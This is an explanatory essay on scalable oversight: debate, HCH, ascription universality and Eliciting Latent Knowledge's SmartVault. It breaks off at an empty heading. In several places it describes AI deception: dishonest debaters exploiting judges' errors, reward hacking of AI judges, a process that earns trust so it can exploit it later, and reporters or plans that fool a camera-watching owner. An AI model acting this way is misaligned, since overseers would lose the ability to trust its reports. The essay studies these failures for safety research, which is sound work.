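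Alice can replace the unfamiliar method with counting. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who don't have it, 999 also test positive. So 99 of the 1,098 positive results are correct, which is about 9%. The judge can check this with arithmetic. But some methods may not reduce to anything the judge already accepts, and then a debater has to convince her that the method itself is sound. Irving and colleagues think this could be impossible.

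Adding "this method is sound" to the premises doesn't solve the problem, because the judge still needs a way to reason from that premise to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still won't accept the conclusion, and Achilles has to keep adding premises. In the same way, Boolos's one-page proof doesn't help a judge who accepts only first-order steps, since she has no reason to trust the second-order rule it relies on.

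### Machine-checked proof

Software can check an argument's form far more reliably than people can. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by a fixed set of rules. It applies a definition the same way after 80 statements, and the believability of the conclusion doesn't affect the check. Lean's rules allow "all" to range over properties as well as objects, so it can also check short proofs of the kind that Boolos's first-order judge could not accept.

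In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, nobody needs to hold a debate about whether the steps follow, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement, and every definition it depends on, means what the manuscript claims.

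This is easy to get wrong, even with simple arithmetic. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and so does dividing by 0. These conventions are convenient because they give every subtraction and division a value. But they also make "1 ÷ 0 = 0" a theorem, and they make "(*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*" false for some natural numbers, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3.

A formal statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a correct proof because no such primes exist. Most people would notice this, but it could be very hard to spot if the contradictory conditions were spread over several hundred lines of definitions.

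How much the judge has to understand depends on where the unfamiliar concepts appear. Fermat's Last Theorem states that there are no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A school pupil could compare this statement with a formal version after learning a little notation. The known proof uses elliptic curves and modular forms, which take years to learn, but if the kernel has checked the proof, the pupil doesn't have to know about them because they don't appear in the statement.

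OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof that the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, holds for objects called CM abelian varieties. A judge who doesn't know what an abelian variety is can't tell whether a formal statement expresses this result, even if the kernel accepts the proof. She would have to do the work of tracing the definitions back to terms she knows.

So a formal proof can use any number of missing concepts between its premises and its conclusion. This would suit the AI that recommends a drug because of an unnamed pattern in how proteins fold, since both the recommendation and the predicted recovery are in plain words. But nobody has axioms about proteins and patients from which a recovery follows, so the AI cannot write a proof for the kernel to check.

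### How well people check form

Outside mathematics, a person has to check each step. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at judging logical statements that contain words they don't understand. Psychologists have studied a similar question by giving people syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) with the same form but different content.

The best-known experiments are in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). In the first, 24 undergraduates each read four short passages and said whether a conclusion necessarily followed from each. In one example, the premises are that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe, but not that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which everyone knows is true.

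Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments with slightly different problems. The table gives the percentage of conclusions participants accepted as valid in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

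In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions just as often when the argument was invalid as when it was valid. Participants in the second experiment who saw only the premises gave similar answers, so the effect did not depend on the passages. In the third, the instructions stressed that participants should say yes if and only if the conclusion followed, but they still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. More recently, Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 participants and found that they were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

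Evans and colleagues used no problems with unknown words, so their study does not test a judge who lacks a concept. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. They gave people and language models new problems with believable, unbelievable and nonsense content. People showed the usual belief bias on syllogisms. When the words were nonsense, people leaned slightly towards calling an argument valid, but their answers still depended somewhat on whether it was valid.

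Most people answered correctly when Lampinen and colleagues asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and using nonsense words instead made little difference. They did much worse on the Wason selection task, a harder problem that asks which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose the 3 instead of the 7. Participants did not perform significantly better than chance overall, though the slower ones were more accurate. Lampinen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right.

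This is moderately encouraging for leaves that involve one very simple step, but less so for the functor inference, which has three premises. A tendency to call nonsense arguments valid would also help whichever debater defends a step, honest or not.

A judge who does not know a word at least has no prior belief about the claim that could bias her. This protection may be weak in practice, because technical terms are often everyday words. "Free", "stable" and "normal" all have special meanings in mathematics, and a judge may think she understands them. Debaters could replace such terms with letters before asking her to check the step.

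Unlike a judge in a debate, the participants in these experiments also had no debater to point out invalid inferences. An honest debater can show that the argument about addictive things and cigarettes is invalid by keeping its form and changing the words: no cats are dogs, and some animals are dogs, so some cats are not animals. Anyone can see that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the form must be invalid. A dishonest debater can never find such a counterexample to a valid inference. Debaters might therefore make people considerably better at checking form than these results suggest, though the experiments did not test this.

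### Debates in front of human judges

Experiments on debate have mostly studied judges who lack information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge decided when to end the debate.

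Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancy, where they talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the cases where a debate misled the judge, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater might have found. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

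These judges were missing a text, and the debaters could show them parts of it. The judges generally had the concepts to understand a quoted passage. When a judge lacks a concept, no passage an honest debater could quote would have the same effect.

In a newer experiment, neither side had a hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for a set of studies on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing factual statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

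Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left them at about 50%. This is useful evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges were still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The judges in this experiment lacked facts and sometimes held false beliefs. Some had probably never heard of mirror life, but a debater can explain it in a sentence. Other questions used only ordinary concepts. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concerned exploratory research. Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple because its difficulty came from specialist content rather than many steps of reasoning.

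One part of the experiment comes closer to testing whether judges gained understanding they could reuse. After the debate, some participants answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because someone who learned that supersonic airliners once existed could answer several related questions without learning any new concept.

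The physics debates that Barnes described are more relevant to missing concepts, because their judges were laypeople. No experiment seems to separate the two problems. Researchers could give every judge the same facts, explain a concept to only half of the judges, and compare how well the two groups judge the same leaf questions. They could also replace the concept's name with a nonsense word to see how much the judges rely on form.

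Results with AI judges cannot replace tests with human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that training with debate made a model less likely to exploit a weaker AI judge's mistakes on mathematics problems, but the study used no human judges.

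### What UK AISI's safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's sketch of one concerns an AI agent that does AI research for its developer inside an offline datacentre. It compares debate with an ideal process, *M*, that would construct every possible argument and counterargument and consult simulated human judges about every path. Running *M* would take far too much computation, but if debate gives almost the same answers as *M*, and *M*'s answers are mostly true, then debate's answers are also mostly true.

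This argument needs what UK AISI calls good human input. People's judgements must not contain too much systematic error, and the AI model that imitates those judgements during training must match them closely enough. UK AISI expects this to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. It suggests comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledges that success there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. It also says nobody yet knows how low the systematic error has to be.

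In the sketch, random mistakes matter less than systematic ones because they should average out during training. If judges are right 60% of the time on some kind of leaf, an honest debater still earns more than a dishonest one over thousands of debates. But judges who don't understand a leaf at all may be right only 50% of the time, and then their verdicts give the debaters no reason to be honest about it, even though the mistakes are random. If the judges rely on something other than the argument's merits, such as how confident a debater sounds, their mistakes become systematic, and training will teach the debaters to sound confident.

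A judge's average accuracy may also poorly predict how she will do against trained debaters. Suppose an honest argument has 100 leaves, all of them true, and she would correctly accept 95. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest opponent who can predict her mistakes only has to steer the dispute to one of the other five. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases and do not show how judges would cope with claims chosen to exploit them.

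UK AISI suggests allowing debaters to block claims that people are likely to misjudge. An honest debater could use this to keep the judge from having to answer a leaf that relies on a concept the judge lacks. The debaters would then have to find an argument for the conclusion that doesn't depend on that leaf, and if there isn't one, the question would go unanswered. A dishonest debater could try to block a leaf that the judge would have answered correctly, so somebody would have to decide which requests to block should be accepted.

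## Reasoning that works but comes with no argument

A judge can check an argument only if someone gives her one. People sometimes reach correct answers in ways they cannot explain, and AI systems may do this much more often.

### The Ramanujan objection

The standard example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In a well-known story, he hears a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The task is to find *n* and a house *x* such that the numbers to the left of *x* add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a whole number plus a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

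In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives this story as a reason to doubt the factored cognition hypothesis. If the answer came to Ramanujan in a flash, there seem to be no subquestions he could have handed to anyone else. Alex Zhu raises the same problem for HCH in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. Mathematicians have now proved nearly all of the nearly 3,900 results Ramanujan compiled, so Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's work, but doubts that they could reproduce the thinking that found the results.

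The answer to the street puzzle is much easier to check than to find. The answer is *n* = 288 and *x* = 204, and anyone can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. Finding it requires solving *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, the condition for the two totals to be equal, which rearranges to (2*n* + 1)² − 2(2*x*)² = 1. This is a Pell equation, and its solutions come from cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at different points. One of the resulting fractions is 577/408, which gives 2*n* + 1 = 577 and 2*x* = 408.

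A commenter under Zhu's post thinks this derivation makes the story much less mysterious, because an experienced mathematician could spot the Pell equation within a minute and the link to continued fractions is standard. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who worked through the proofs of the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan once remarked that 1729, the number of a taxi, is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Berndt, Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge.

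So Ramanujan may be a poor example of inexplicable insight. But this doesn't help decomposition much, because a mathematician needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice to spot the equation. A person in HCH who has 15 minutes can't get that practice if they don't already have it.

Shah thinks that a large enough tree of people might cope. They could start with general questions, such as how best to think about a problem of this kind. They could also try an enormous number of approaches, find intuitions that work, and rely on them for that reason. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, objected that training a model to imitate an exponentially large search doesn't make the search feasible. Training helps if the tree is huge only because people are inefficient. Shah replied that if someone can solve a problem almost instantly, a more efficient method must exist, though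 it is an open question whether training would find it. Shlegeris put the chance that factored cognition basically works at 30% to 50%. Shah said that a day of thought could leave his own estimate anywhere between 20% and 80%.

### The step that nobody breaks down

Harth argues that intuition isn't a separate kind of thinking. He thinks people say they used intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards, but they can't observe most of the work behind their other results either. Most people know that 5 × 8 = 40 without noticing any calculation. Harth calls such operations primitives, because the thinker can't see any parts in them. A computer scientist may have a primitive for 2¹⁰ = 1024, while most people would have to keep doubling 2.

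HCH and debate both rely on a step that a human does without decomposing it further. In HCH the human combines subanswers, and in debate the human rules on the last statement. People do this with whatever primitives they have. Harth thinks new primitives usually require talent and a great deal of experience, more than either procedure can supply while it runs. The procedure can start with experts, but an expert's primitives may still be very different from the AI's.

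### Checking an answer and knowing what the AI knows

In the street puzzle, we can be sure that 204 is right by checking it, without knowing how Ramanujan found it. But a supervisor who checks only an AI's answer can miss something important that the AI knows.

Shah gives an example, credited to Christiano, in which an AI system with access to a million books writes a novel by combining plot points and passages from a few of them. The novel seems original and very good. The supervisor might have to read all million books to discover the copying from the text alone, even if the AI read only ten. Supervising the AI would then take far more work than running it. Shah's solution is a supervisor who knows everything the AI knows, including that it copied and why.

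A debate could handle this case if Bob had access to the information Alice used, because he could name the book and the page. But if the novel's defect could be described only with a concept the judge lacks, Bob could know about the defect and still be unable to explain it to the judge.

### Ascription universality

In 2019, Christiano proposed a definition of what it would mean for a supervisor to know everything a computation knows. Let *A* be a question-answering system, such as HCH or a debate, and let *C* be a computation, such as a neural network. People find out what *A* believes by asking it and accepting its answer.

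They can't rely on asking *C*, which may not use human language and may not answer honestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it:

- People can put questions to *C* in some special encoding and interpret its answers.
- They can assume that *C* is trying to achieve something and work out which beliefs would make sense of its choices. For example, the moves of a chess program may imply a view of how much a pawn is worth.
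- They can ask how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 but would have output 0 if that number were composite, it "knows" that 113,327 is prime.
- They can do any of this for a part of *C*, or for *C* under particular conditions.

These methods may produce quite different beliefs, and *A* has to compete with all of them. A method is unreasonable if it does the difficult reasoning itself. For instance, a program that always outputs "yes" answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the program knows the theorem is true.

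*A* also has to be better informed than *C*, but requiring *A* to be more accurate about everything would be too strict. Suppose one forecaster sees dark clouds and raises her estimate of the chance of rain from 30% to 60%, while another hasn't looked outside and stays at 30%. If it doesn't rain, the better-informed forecaster was further off.

Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer who compares the two. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, dominates another, 𝔼², if the following holds for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property Φ:

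𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here is what the symbols mean:

- *X* is the quantity in question, for example 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. Bounded means that its value has fixed limits.
- 𝔼¹[*X*] is *A*'s estimate of *X*, and 𝔼²[*X*] is the estimate ascribed to *C*. Each of 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² is like an infinite table of estimates.
- 𝔼 without a number is the observer's own expectation, an average weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is.
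- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two tables, and the vertical bar means "given". A nice property is, roughly, one that is simple to define and that someone could confirm from finitely many approximate entries.

So whatever the observer learns about the two sets of estimates, her best guess at *X* is the estimate she expects from *A*. Suppose she hears that *A*'s estimate of the chance of rain is about 70% and *C*'s is about 20%. If *A* dominates *C*, her estimate is also about 70%. If *C*'s estimate would pull hers down to 60%, she thinks it reflects something that *A*'s doesn't, so *A* doesn't dominate *C*.

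No single system can dominate every possible computation, so Christiano gives *A* more resources when *C* is more complex, and writes the result as *A*[*C*]. A family of such systems is ascription universal if, for every *C*, the answers of *A*[*C*] dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to *C*. He hopes that *A*[*C*] needs to be only slightly more powerful than *C*. In practical versions, *A*[*C*] could also inspect *C* and its training data.

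#### The observer and the language

The definition depends on the observer. She has to trust *A* over herself as well as over *C*, so *A* must know whatever she knows. A chemist, for example, shouldn't expect a debate to be universal if the judge knows less chemistry than she does and the debate doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

Universality also doesn't guarantee that *A* is right. Suppose *C* proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. An observer from whose viewpoint *A* is universal expects *A* to know about any backdoor that works, but *C* might still get lucky. An observer who is easily persuaded might trust an *A* whose answers are convincing and wrong. Christiano considers the subjective condition good enough because people worry about AI for reasons they can see, and universality would remove those reasons. However, it would remove them only from the viewpoint of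 the observer who applies the test.

For missing concepts, the language people use to question *A* matters most. Christiano suggests English with compound terms of any length. This covers concepts with extremely long definitions, but if a concept has no definition in the language, nobody can ask *A* about it directly. Christiano notes that a belief nobody can put into words may still have consequences that people can ask about. For example, an unnamed pattern in proteins may imply that a patient will recover.

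### Methods that people could follow

Most of Christiano's examples concern a *C* that searches through programs for one, *f*, that accurately predicts the answers to past questions, and then uses *f* to answer new ones. Machine learning works roughly this way. *A* can't ignore what *f* implies about the world just because nobody understands *f*, since its past success is a good reason to expect it to be right.

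In the easiest case, *f* makes short deductions from statements that people understand. It might assume that a certain poker player's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. HCH can follow these deductions, work out how well the assumption predicts past games, and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose people initially give the assumption a 1% chance, and the record of past games is 200 times as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:99 to 200:99, or a probability of about 67%. As the evidence builds up, HCH can adopt the assumption and reach the same conclusions as *f*.

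HCH has a harder task if *f* makes its predictions by simulating physics. Suppose *f* simulates a room with two people in it, atom by atom. HCH can test the simulated physics against past observations, but it isn't obvious from the atomic positions whether the two people are arguing. HCH also needs a bridging hypothesis, a claim about which arrangements of atoms correspond to people, anger and so on. It would have to search for one that explains high-level facts it already knows, such as what people in the room said.

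### A matrix with unlabelled rows

Christiano's most detailed example is a method that people would find alien. In it, *f* fills in a matrix *M*, a square table of numbers whose rows and columns stand for the same events. The entry *M*ᵢⱼ represents the chance that events *i* and *j* both happen, so *M*ᵢᵢ is the chance that event *i* happens.

Known facts put limits on the entries. *M* also has to be positive semidefinite. This means that if we give each event a value of 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, multiply the values by any weights we like, add them up and square the total, the average implied by *M* can't be negative. Among the matrices that meet these conditions, *f* picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. (Christiano maximises the logarithm of the determinant, which gives the same matrix.)

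Here is a small invented example in which only one entry, *t*, is unknown:

| | Event 0 | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | *t* |
| Event 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Event 2 | *t* | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The determinant is 0.06 + 0.12*t* − 0.5*t*². It is largest when *t* = 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.12, where it equals 0.0672. The judge can check this by trying other values, such as 0.11 and 0.13, which both give 0.06715. In Christiano's version, *f* outputs the top-left entry, which might be the chance that the stock market will go up today, but the principle is the same.

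The judge can check the arithmetic without knowing what events 0 and 2 are. But the arithmetic gives her no reason to believe that the two events will happen together 12% of the time. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The same rule also gives 24% if we add a fourth row for an event that always happens. Both calculations are correct, so she would need some other reason to prefer one of them.

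There is a mathematical argument for why this kind of method tends to produce accurate beliefs, but Christiano doesn't think a universal reasoner can count on finding such arguments. The argument might be much harder to find than *f*, and a version that people could understand might be much longer than *f*. He also doubts that every good method has a clean argument for it. Without an argument, *A* would have to learn from *f*'s success both what the rows mean and whether to trust the entries.

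### Finding out what the rows mean

A bridging hypothesis for the matrix assigns an event to each row. Suppose a hypothesis is that event 0 is "the stock market goes up today" and event 2 is "the stock market goes up by more than 2% today". Event 2 can't happen without event 0, so the chance of both has to equal the chance of event 2, which is 0.4. But *f* set the entry for both to 0.12, so the hypothesis is wrong.

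If event 2 is "the price of oil falls" instead, nothing in the matrix contradicts the hypothesis. Many other labels would also fit a matrix with three rows. A matrix with thousands of rows would have far more relationships, and most wrong labels would presumably violate some of them. A simple set of labels that fitted them all would very probably be related to what the rows represent.

Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian reasoner could make use of this. The claim that *f* makes good predictions is complicated, because *f* is complicated, so the reasoner looks for a simpler claim that would explain it. One explanation is that *f* follows the rules implied by certain labels and, as a separate fact, predicts well. Another is that, under those labels, the real world tends to match the matrix with the largest determinant. The second explanation accounts for both the rules and the good predictions,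 so it may be simpler overall. The reasoner would then have grounds to believe the other entries too, including ones nobody has tested.

Christiano also hopes that finding a bridging hypothesis isn't much harder than finding *f*. If a physics simulation predicts facts about people, the program that contains it must already encode some of the connection between atoms and people. This seems most plausible for the facts that *f* had to predict in training. If *f* was trained only to predict when people would leave the room, it may encode very little about how to recognise that one of them is lying.

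Even a successful search has to end in a description that the judge can understand. Event 1 might be a condition of financial markets that no economist has described. *A* could perhaps use an enormous compound term for it, but if no such term exists, *A* cannot express Event 1 in the judge's language.

### Processes that design other processes

An AI might also use a method that has almost no track record. People do this when they write a program and trust it after a few tests because they know why it should work. Similarly, *C* might contain a process *f* that designs a new reasoning process, *g*, and immediately uses it.

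Christiano answers that an otherwise universal system would know what *f* knows, including why *g* should work. It could then try to dominate *g* in the same way, but with *f*'s knowledge added to its own. He is tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque methods that just work. His answer relies on *f* having reasons that *A* can discover. If *f* arrived at *g* the way Ramanujan supposedly arrived at his continued fraction, *A* would still need a track record.

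### The cost of reverse-engineering

Wei Dai, who has discussed these ideas with Christiano at length, questions Christiano's assumption that HCH with a budget of *k* × *N*, for some fairly small *k*, can dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of *N*. Dai thinks HCH would have to reverse-engineer the computation, and that the work required could grow much faster than *N*. For example, if *N* is a million hours of work and *k* is 10, HCH needs 10 million hours, but if the work grows with the square of *N*, it needs a trillion.

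In Dai's view, an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Ramanujan might require a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident to be in unproved mathematical claims. HCH would have to develop the theory and then recognise that the prover uses an approximation of it. One commenter suggested that, if HCH is only screening computations for danger, it could reject anything it can't understand within its budget. This would take less work, but it would mean giving up the theorem prover.

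Dai also worried that amplification could never match ordinary machine learning. If the supervisor understands everything the model does, then training amounts to writing a program by adjusting its parameters, and it would probably be easier to write the program directly. But people use machine learning because they can't write such programs well.

Christiano replied that the supervisor has to know only which facts the model "knows", and doesn't have to fully understand what it does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. He thinks a regression probably doesn't "know" anything its user doesn't, even though running one is much easier than designing the same model by hand. This is a fair answer to the claim that the supervisor must redo all the model's work. It doesn't show that the facts inside a large neural network would be easy to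 find, and Dai's concern about the budget remains.

### Trust based on a track record

Christiano allows *A* to use an intuition without explaining it if the intuition has been right before and only makes predictions of a kind that people can check. A problem arises when the intuition also implies things that nobody can check. For example, suppose mathematicians have confirmed 1,000 claims made by some process *P*, and *P* now makes a claim that they can't test.

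The mathematicians might believe that *P* makes true claims, or that *P* makes true claims only when someone can check them. Both hypotheses predict the 1,000 successes perfectly, so the successes don't change the odds between them. If the mathematicians thought the first hypothesis was ten times as likely as the second at the start, they should still think so after a million successes.

Christiano thinks it can be reasonable to trust *P* if the simpler hypothesis, that *P* just makes true claims, was more likely to begin with. Dai objected that the other hypothesis could still have a probability of almost 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and it seems to depend entirely on the starting odds. But Dai's broader concern doesn't require a figure that high. If the odds are 10 to 1 that each process is trustworthy,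 the chance that ten independent processes all are is only about 39%.

Christiano added that *P* probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe just by being wrong about things that nobody can check. *P* could cause one if it had aims of its own, made true claims to earn people's trust, and planned to exploit that trust later. Nothing in its output would reveal the plan, however long people watched. To dominate *P*, *A* would have to know about the plan, so in this case ascription universality requires *A* to look inside *P*.

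If a supervisor could do this, it would help a great deal but might not be enough. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shah pointed out that universality covers only what an AI knows now. An AI might honestly expect to remain cooperative, then stop cooperating in a situation it hadn't foreseen. Shlegeris was less worried, because developers could select for systems that predict their own behaviour accurately. He thought about half of his safety concerns would be resolved if a supervisor always knew when an AI was trying to deceive it.

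### What remains informal

Christiano presents his definition of ascription universality as preliminary. He hopes to find a better one that doesn't depend on the observer, but this would probably require an account of when a belief is justified. Philosophers have long worked on similar problems without producing what he needs. He also calls his argument about bridging hypotheses speculative, and he has no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that covers it.

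Christiano doesn't expect even idealised versions of HCH or debate to be universal if the people in them can receive arbitrarily complex inputs, because some inputs would probably make those people behave badly. He would therefore restrict what they see, but this may also prevent them from using some of their knowledge. For example, a doctor who can read only one sentence of a patient's file at a time may not be able to use what she has learned from reading thousands of complete files.

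Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, found a gap in the definition. Suppose a training process searches for ways to deceive people and stores the results in a network as a table of responses. The finished network only looks up the right response, so a reasonable method might not ascribe any deceptive belief to it. Hubinger concluded that the supervisor has to be universal with respect to the whole training process.

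There is no exact test for whether a way of ascribing beliefs is reasonable. A commenter objected that inferring an agent's beliefs from its outputs requires assumptions about how irrational it is. Christiano doesn't have to pick one correct set of beliefs, since *A* must compete with every reasonable set, but he still has to decide which sets are reasonable. His example about prime numbers requires asking what a program would have done if a prime number had been composite, which is logically impossible, and he isn't sure that this question has a precise meaning. The simulated room raises the same issue. If its atoms imply that one of the two people is angry, it is unclear whether the simulation already "knows" this or whether whoever translates the atoms into English works it out.

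## Eliciting latent knowledge: translating from the AI's model of the world

Someone who wants to know whether anyone in the simulated room is angry needs a translation from the simulation's variables into her own. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI system to provide such translations honestly. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

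### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and devices, and the owner doesn't know how to operate them all. She can watch the diamond through a camera, but she has an AI operate the devices.

The main part of this AI is a predictor. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating. The owner doesn't have to understand the actions, because she judges only the result.

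Actions that put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can get as good a rating as actions that stop the thief. The owner could install more cameras or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions are sensible but don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough AI might find a plan that defeats every sensor. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI systems.

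However, the predictor has information that the video lacks. Suppose a thief is going to cover the lens with a picture of the diamond. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, something in its calculations must reflect the picture. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions like this one, which people already understand and have a clear answer to. They call this narrow elicitation.

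### Two models of the same room

To work out what the reporter should do, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. For example, whether the camera shows a diamond depends on whether the diamond is there and whether something covers the lens. If we know the values of some variables, we can calculate probabilities for the others.

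The predictor starts with the first part of the video and the actions, infers the other variables in its net, and uses them to predict the rest of the video. A person starts with the whole video and the actions and infers the variables in her own net. Both nets contain the video and the actions, but they may share nothing else.

Suppose the predictor has a variable for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*) that records what is there. The person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A program can go through the positions, find the diamond, and check which of the three places it is in. If the predictor spreads its probability over several positions, the program adds up the probabilities for each place. With a 2% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal, a 1% chance that it is on the vault floor and a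 97% chance that it is somewhere in the pack, the person's variable should be 3% "inside the SmartVault" and 97% "in a robber's pack". The program also needs to identify which positions make up a pack, so even this simple translation depends on others.

A reporter that works out the person's variables in this way and answers questions from them is a direct translator. It tells the owner what she should believe, given what the predictor knows. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person would conclude from them, which is what the owner would believe anyway.

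### The same answers in training

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases that are easy enough for people to label correctly. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people would notice any theft or tampering. The hope is that the reporter will then answer honestly in harder cases too, because translating from the predictor's model of the world may be the easiest way to get the answers right.

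Here are five possible cases, with each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" The first four could appear in the training data.

| Case | Predicted video | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The vault traps a thief | Thief caught, diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
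| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | A hand, then a photo | No | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera without a trace, then takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters have a perfect score on the first four cases, so training could produce either. If people mislabelled even one case, the human simulator would do better, because it would reproduce the mistake. In the fifth case, the human simulator gives the owner the same wrong answer she would have reached by watching the video. The AI's search would again favour plans that fool her.

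Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it fails. A single plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy. They focus on the worst case because a strategy that works for human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passes that level, with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

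### Finding better labels

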